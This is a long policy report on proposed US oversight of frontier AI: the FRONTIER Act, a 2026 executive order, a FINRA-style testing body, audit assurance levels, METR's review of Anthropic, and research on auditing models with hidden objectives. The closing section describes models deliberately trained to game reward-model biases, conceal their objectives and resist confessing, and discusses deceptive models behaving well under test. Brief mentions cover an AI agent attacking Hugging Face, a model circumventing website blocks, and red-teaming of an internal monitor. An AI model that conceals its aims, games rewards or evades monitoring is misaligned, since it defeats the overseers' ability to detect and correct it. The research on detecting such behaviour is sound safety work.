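- On 1 March 2028, large developers would need a framework and would have to hire their first auditor.
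- If the first suitable IVO got its licence on 1 January 2028, very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. Its first report could arrive six months later.

For a year, then, large developers would have no enforceable duty to publish a framework, although California already requires one. If no firm qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. Congress could close the year-long gap by letting states enforce each existing duty until its federal replacement takes effect.

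### From the June draft to the bill

The bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. It also covered matters that had little to do with frontier models, such as an extension of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

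House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a 74-page bill, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as stand-alone and drawn from the earlier one. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development in general for three years, while the July bill would pre-empt a narrower set of laws with no end date. The June draft gave the job of licensing IVOs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Commerce Department, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). The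 July bill gives it to the new Under Secretary.

The bill, H.R. 9925, remains a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party, and its referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and hoped to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

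The incidents made lawmakers more willing to act, at least in public. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found broader willingness to regulate AI development in mid-September but warned that the process might not be quick. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

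Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models in front of technology executives on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as PBS reports in *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

The order asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The rejected draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying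 firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, the order selects models by measured capability. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

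This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a model with strong hacking skills would be covered however little compute its training used. But the tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered if its hacking skills were mediocre. The government also can't find out whether a model is covered until the developer submits it, and under a voluntary scheme the developer can decline.

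The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but a secret threshold is harder to justify because a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats competing companies alike. The government could publish a general description of the level of hacking ability at which a model is covered without revealing any questions.

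### A testing body modelled on FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit organisation. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Members fund it through fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

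Hassabis proposed a body of this kind to test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the review before deploying a model in the United States.

| | FRONTIER Act assessment | June executive order | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Licensed private firm | Government | Body modelled on FINRA |
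| Timing | At least every six months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Compulsory | Yes, for very large developers | No | Not at first |
| Power over a release | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce | None | Release depends on passing, once the review is compulsory |

The compulsory version of Hassabis's plan comes closest to certifying models, because the government could forbid the release of a model that had not been reviewed. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a very large developer could release a new model months before its IVO reported on it.

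A review of up to 30 days would be long enough for automated tests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but too short for some of the most informative studies. The trial described in the first section needed about 64 people in each group to rule out serious help with biological weapons, and recruiting, screening and testing 128 volunteers could easily take more than a month. The developer could start such a trial on an earlier version of the model, but the examiner would then have to judge how much the final version had changed.

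A shared testing body would also prevent developers from choosing a lenient examiner. Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for building a competitive market of verifiers. Competition can improve quality when buyers want a thorough product, but a developer choosing an IVO may prefer an easy examination. Edelman's study of TRUSTe and the Gujarat trial both suggest that examiners can be lenient when the companies they examine choose them. But if the shared testing body were weak, its tests would be inadequate for every developer.

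### Industry influence and barriers to entry

The most serious objection to a FINRA for AI is that the industry would control it. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the lessons of financial crises to argue that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history gives this some support. In 2009, a committee of its board reported that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford from at least five sources, years before his multibillion-dollar fraud collapsed. But government oversight also failed in that case. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

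This model would be harder to apply to AI than to brokerage because there are so few AI companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little in fees. If five developers paid equal shares of a testing body's budget, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its income. The developers would also employ many of the people who know how to write the tests. Congress could reduce the funding problem by setting the fees in law and giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board. The staffing problem would remain, and it affects IVOs and the EU's AI Office as well.

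Smaller companies worry that the rules will protect the largest ones. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by exempting companies below its "large developer" tier from audits. A company that has just entered that tier has spent at least $1 billion over three years, an average of at least $333 million a year. A hypothetical $3 million audit would add about 0.9% to a year's spending at that level.

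The objection is stronger against the executive order. According to The Next Web, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the rules, but most of the industry has not seen them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs are unhappy about this. They don't know which models the rules cover or who the trusted partners are. A start-up could plan for strict rules if they were published, but it can't budget for these without seeing them.

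### Delay and the power to block a release

A compulsory review would delay releases but need not make them less frequent. A developer that finishes a model every month and waits 30 days for each review would still release twelve a year, each a month later. The delay matters more if a foreign rival is only a few months behind, which is the concern Trump raised about China. Delaying a security fix by a month would also be harmful, so the testing body would need a faster procedure for small updates.

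The deeper worry is that officials could misuse an approval power, for example to punish a company whose chatbot criticises the president. For this kind of reason, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator controlled by the White House and wants independent bodies to set standards and audit companies. He notes that developers already have internal safety systems. Those systems would give auditors records to check, but they don't ensure that the developers' own standards are strict enough.

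The FRONTIER Act limits the danger better than a general approval power would. Developers could release models without permission, and the government would have to justify each emergency order. But the government could act only once a catastrophe was imminent, which may be too late for a model whose weights are already public.

Private organisations may exercise government power only under government supervision. For that reason, a federal appeals court in 2024 barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A testing body that could keep models off the market would probably have to allow similar appeals to a public agency. Brokers must join FINRA because Congress requires it, and an executive order could not impose the same duty on AI developers, so the testing body would also need legislation.

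A voluntary review can also become hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June order as voluntary but with mandatory implications. A developer that declined might fear losing government contracts, for example, and it would have no right of appeal because the review was not formally required.

### What the White House has done since

The administration finished the rules for its voluntary scheme by the deadline in early August. It would not say what they contained, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reports that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that the tests and thresholds are classified. The White House scheduled a discussion of the framework with companies for 4 August, according to CBS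 News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune reports that those who attended agreed to the arrangement.

The plan for a FINRA-like regulator is less advanced. The administration was considering one in July, with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg reported, in an account summarised by Wallstreetcn, that the regulator would report to the SEC, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the proposal, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The SEC has experience supervising a self-regulator but little experience testing AI models, so it would have to hire people who could judge the quality of the new body's tests.

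Industry and the administration now look less likely to converge soon on such a body than three policy experts suggested on 23 July in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump still opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

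## AI Assurance Levels and an outside review of Anthropic

The FRONTIER Act would license the firms that assess AI developers, but readers of a report could not tell from the licence how closely the firm had looked. Two examiners might reach the same conclusion, one after a week with documents the developer had picked and the other after months with its raw data. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. Brundage, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that month. The nonprofit researches standards for audits and campaigns for them, but it was not set up to carry out audits itself.

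In November, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on a large amount of internal data. The assessment is a good case for trying out the levels.

### What the four levels mean

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much a reader must take on trust to accept an audit's findings. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Higher levels cost more and take longer because the auditor assumes less, checks more claims directly and examines more of the company. The auditor is also supposed to get more access, which can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

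The third column below applies each level to the invented claim from the first section and is only an illustration.

| Level | What the auditor does | How it might check "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons" | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Read the test report and repeat some tests on the released model | Frontier developers generally, as a starting point |
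| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Go through the raw records, interview the testers and ask whether staff use a more capable unreleased model | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Run its own tests on every version the company has | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |
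| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Also establish that the company has no hidden model and has not falsified its records | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best practice at the time they wrote, so even this lowest level would have been an improvement for most developers. They expect some future systems to warrant the highest levels.

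They define frontier systems as those whose capabilities are no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and focus on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Defining frontier systems by capability avoids the problems of a compute threshold, but it has the same weakness as the EU's relative test, because a company could leave the group by falling behind even if its model remained as dangerous as before.

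### Why the audit covers the company

A model can do a lot of harm even if its developer never releases it. Staff may use it to write security software, or a thief may copy the weights. An auditor who examined only released products would miss both. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. A model could do well in every test even if hundreds of employees could copy it or an executive under pressure to launch could overrule the testers.

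The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as chatbot addiction. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice goes beyond the Illinois audit and could show that a company follows its own rules but still does worse than its competitors.

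### Guarding against deception

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a company can cheat on a test even when the laboratory runs it honestly and measures correctly. Software in about 11 million cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

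An AI developer could do something similar by recognising an evaluator's account and sending questions from it to a more cautious version of the model. The auditor could copy the West Virginia researchers by opening ordinary accounts under other names and comparing the answers. That would not work for models used only inside the company, and it would not reveal whether somebody had deleted unfavourable test results before the auditor arrived.

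An AAL-4 audit would have to rule out all of these, and researchers are working on ways to do it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's weights or computers. One of the methods was recomputation, in which an auditor repeats part of the developer's work and compares the results. Suppose a developer hands over a log of its training run, divided into short segments, and has falsified 2% of them. An auditor who repeats 150 segments at random will hit at least one false segment with probability

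1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Repeating a segment may not give exactly the same weights, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Recomputation also can't reveal a training run that the developer left out of the log. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use might help detect one, because training uses a lot of electricity.

### What Anthropic showed METR

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the safeguards against them. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used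 mostly to analyse data.

METR called its access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power spent on each stage, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders can use that date to place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones.

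METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

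The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

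The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with a near tripling. METR also used evidence it could not publish, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

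Staff voting in informal polls thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures could both be right, because some work can't be hurried. If 55% of a project went 12 times as fast and the remaining 45% went no faster, the whole project would take

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so it would be only twice as fast.

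### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

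This is a real example of the difficulty with the invented sentence about biological weapons. An auditor who only compared Anthropic's sentence with its records would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR asked what readers would conclude from it, and nobody could measure this acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The sentence did match Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private, which readers needed to judge how close the company was to a factor of two.

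The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

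METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor could therefore have approved the February report if asked only whether its conclusion was true, but not if asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported it.

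### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

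METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a big improvement on PwC's assessments of Facebook, where the public learned years later that the redactions had covered a finding of weak oversight. It is also better than METR's practice earlier in the year. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

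Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If METR had described a more efficient way to train models, competitors could have copied it, and the risks METR was studying might have arrived sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

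METR is the only outside party known to have seen the evidence for an estimate that affects public policy, so a second reader with full access would help. The EU's AI Office receives almost unredacted model reports from companies that signed its code, and the Massachusetts proposal would have evaluators review whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

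### Which level METR's assessment reached

METR was not trying to audit the whole company, so a modest rating is no criticism of its work.

| Feature | What METR had | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A question about the whole company, but only one | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Non-public information | Training data, scores of unreleased models and interviews | AAL-2 |
| Reliance on the company | Anthropic supplied the records, and METR did not test the unreleased models | AAL-1 |
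| Control over the work | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests | AAL-1 |
| Protection against deception | Little, beyond comparing different kinds of evidence | Well short of AAL-4 |

Overall, this looks like an AAL-1 assessment with AAL-2 access to information. The best evidence against a higher rating is METR's unfinished check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part of the work halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but auditors at the higher levels are meant to rely less on the company, and they can't give assurance about a question the company has withdrawn.

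In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. It later acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

A new arrangement could raise the level of later reviews. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. If the team can search Anthropic's systems itself, it will depend less on what the company chooses to hand over.

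METR can also test safeguards by attacking them, which gives better evidence than reading about them. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

### Independence when no money changes hands

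The Gujarat trial suggests that auditors become more truthful when the companies they examine don't choose and pay them. METR took no fee, but it needs developers to give it access. It warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. According to its website, it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so losing one of them would not end its work. But the others might become wary of METR because of how it had treated the first.

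Job offers are another way for a company to influence its examiners. One member of the METR team discussed a role with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which was sensible but depended on METR's own standards. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for omitting pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. He adds that the guidelines can't stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would address most of the employment conflicts but not the problem of access.

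The forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, also sets out conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. It says that companies should use several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree, and that the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. That last condition could be awkward for Anthropic, which has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a business group to sell services built on Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients.

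### Finding the auditors and paying for them

METR's work on Anthropic gives a rough idea of what an audit needs. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is

2.5 × 11/52 ≈ 0.53 person-years.

At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, including overheads, that comes to about $210,000. Any frontier developer could afford this, but the review answered only one question at one company. If regulators wanted ten questions of this size answered at each of five companies, three times a year, the work would take about 79 full-time experts and cost $32 million a year, or $6.3 million per company. The companies could still afford that, but it would be much harder to find 79 people who understand how frontier models work and aren't employed by a developer. That is more than twice the staff that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had in the summer.

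There is also no established profession to recruit from. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes outside checks on AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and suggest that firms lacking some of the expertise form consortia. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes one organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer pick their own. That would apply the main lesson from Gujarat, provided developers could not influence the clearinghouse through its budget.

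Brundage and colleagues also hope that automation will cut costs and allow continuous monitoring. METR's use of Anthropic's models to analyse data suggests how this might work, but it also raises a difficulty. An auditor that relies on the audited company's model has to trust it, but the company would find it hard to accept its confidential data being sent to a competitor's model. Auditors could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers, though it might be somewhat less capable.

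More auditors would not help if the law had them examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In 2024, Wright and colleagues reported finding published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Frontier developers would find it harder to exempt themselves from an audit law, because it is fairly easy to tell who has trained a model above a compute threshold. But such a law could still define the audit too narrowly, as Illinois may have done by limiting it to compliance.

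### Whether the methods are ready

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

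Rapid progress makes this worse. METR published its review 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, those 113 days contained about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks. Once they answer nearly every question correctly, a better model can't score much higher, so an index built on such tests may understate the improvement. Taylor (2026), the chief executive of an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI is not keeping up with its capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools.

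Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors should not wait for mature methods. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and each conclusion to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk, and it could, for example, have made that conclusion expire if Anthropic built a model that scored above a certain level. Brundage and colleagues also propose pilot projects to develop the methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

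The two sides differ most over secrecy. Brundage and colleagues think that publication can't be enough, because many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret, so the public should rely on trustworthy auditors. Cotra thinks that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can work confidentially because accountants have largely agreed on how to measure a profit, but nobody has agreed on how to measure the acceleration of AI research. METR's own figures ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

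Cotra's argument is stronger for questions like that one, where outside researchers with access to the data might find a mistake or a better method. A confidential audit is good enough for simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised on every model, and auditors could start on those now. For the harder questions, developers could at least release old data once it no longer helped competitors. If Anthropic published the redacted evidence after a year, researchers could check how good METR's judgement had been, and readers would know how far to trust its next assessment.

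## Whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective

Cotra's warning that auditing methods are unsettled matters most for a model that conceals its objective. Researchers have begun to test auditors on such models. They train a model to have a secret objective or habit, then measure how often people or software can identify the secret without being told what it is.

### Hubinger's case for testing understanding

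*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) is the clearest early case for certifying that models can be inspected. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed requiring developers to show that they understand what sort of model they have trained and why it turned out that way. The requirement would get stricter as models became more capable.

Hubinger thinks that behavioural tests are not enough because a deceptive model can behave well for as long as the tests last. The examiner then faces a capable opponent, and catching it could be harder than training an honest model. He also worried that if passing such tests came to mean "safe", it could become almost impossible to get developers to work to ensure their models weren't deceptive.

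Hubinger is less worried about tests of capability. If a model pretends to be bad at chemistry, the examiner can train it on chemistry questions. Training penalises wrong answers, so it tends to bring out the hidden ability. But a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so there are no wrong answers for more training to correct. He kept to this distinction in a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023).

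The main difficulty, he concedes, is that nobody knows how a developer could prove it understands a model. He considers several measures and finds a problem with most of them.

| Way to show understanding | Problem |
|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing: name the internal parts that produce a behaviour, scramble the rest, and check that the behaviour survives | An explanation that names the whole model always passes |
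| Auditing games: find what another team has planted in a model | They test the tools, not what the developer understands about its own model |
| Prediction: forecast how the model will act in new situations | A developer could train a similar model and watch what it does, without understanding either |
| Data removal: fix a failure only by deleting training data | Retraining a large model to check this is very expensive |
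| Explaining every past failure | Some future failures may be unrecoverable |

Prediction is also difficult because examiners may be unable to create the situation in which a model would misbehave. The trigger could be a signal that no tester can fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Hubinger therefore wanted guarantees about a model's worst-case behavior, but he also doubted that anyone yet understood a model well enough to catch dangerous failures.

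Explaining past failures looks like the most practical of these for a regulator. For example, it could ask OpenAI why its model got around the blocks on Australian government websites. Explanations after the event are easy to make up, so the regulator should also ask for a prediction it can check, such as which change to the instructions would have prevented the behaviour.

### Four teams and one planted objective

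Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential auditing game in 2025. Models are commonly trained using a second model, the reward model, which scores their answers. These scores have biases, so some features of an answer raise its score without helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers later rebuilt this model on Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained the copy on invented documents and on demonstrations of the behaviours, then taught it to prefer answers that did not reveal its objective. The copy has 52 behaviours that all serve this one objective.

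*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but not how often they would, because three successes in four are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model.

Anthropic then gave the puzzle to an automated auditor, a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use tools for looking inside it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the auditor's ability, because Anthropic had also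 used this puzzle while developing it.

The tools for looking inside the model and the search of its training data were key to finding the model's hidden objective. An outside auditor can use neither without the developer's help.

### What an auditor sees inside a model

A model's activations are hard to read because each of these internal numbers plays a part in many concepts. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites them in a more readable form. If x is the list of activations at one word, the autoencoder approximates it as

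x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this word. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately with very few features at a time, so almost all the f values are zero. They name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. For example, they might name a feature "government oversight" if it is strong in texts about parliaments and regulators.

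Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. An automated auditor found this habit in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because it showed features about AI governance even in answers to generic questions, and the auditor then asked about AI policy.

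The features gave the auditor a lead, which the model's answers confirmed. They weren't proof on their own, since a model may have good reasons to represent AI governance. For now, examiners should probably treat most such evidence as a lead to check. Two tools that don't use the model's internals did better in this case, with 15 successes in 16 attempts.

### Success rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench test set to compare auditing tools on many models. It has 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The team trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents about the model. It then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, giving 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Without this training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed in response to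 about half of the test prompts, according to the team's summary of the work.

The automated auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that gets the target to continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
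| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the auditor worse. The "honesty" changes often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these. In other cases, the auditor had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

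Success rates varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest type of model, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. On the hardest type, which had learned its behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it was 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that type. The tools that look inside a model helped somewhat on the easiest type but did slightly worse than chat on the hardest.

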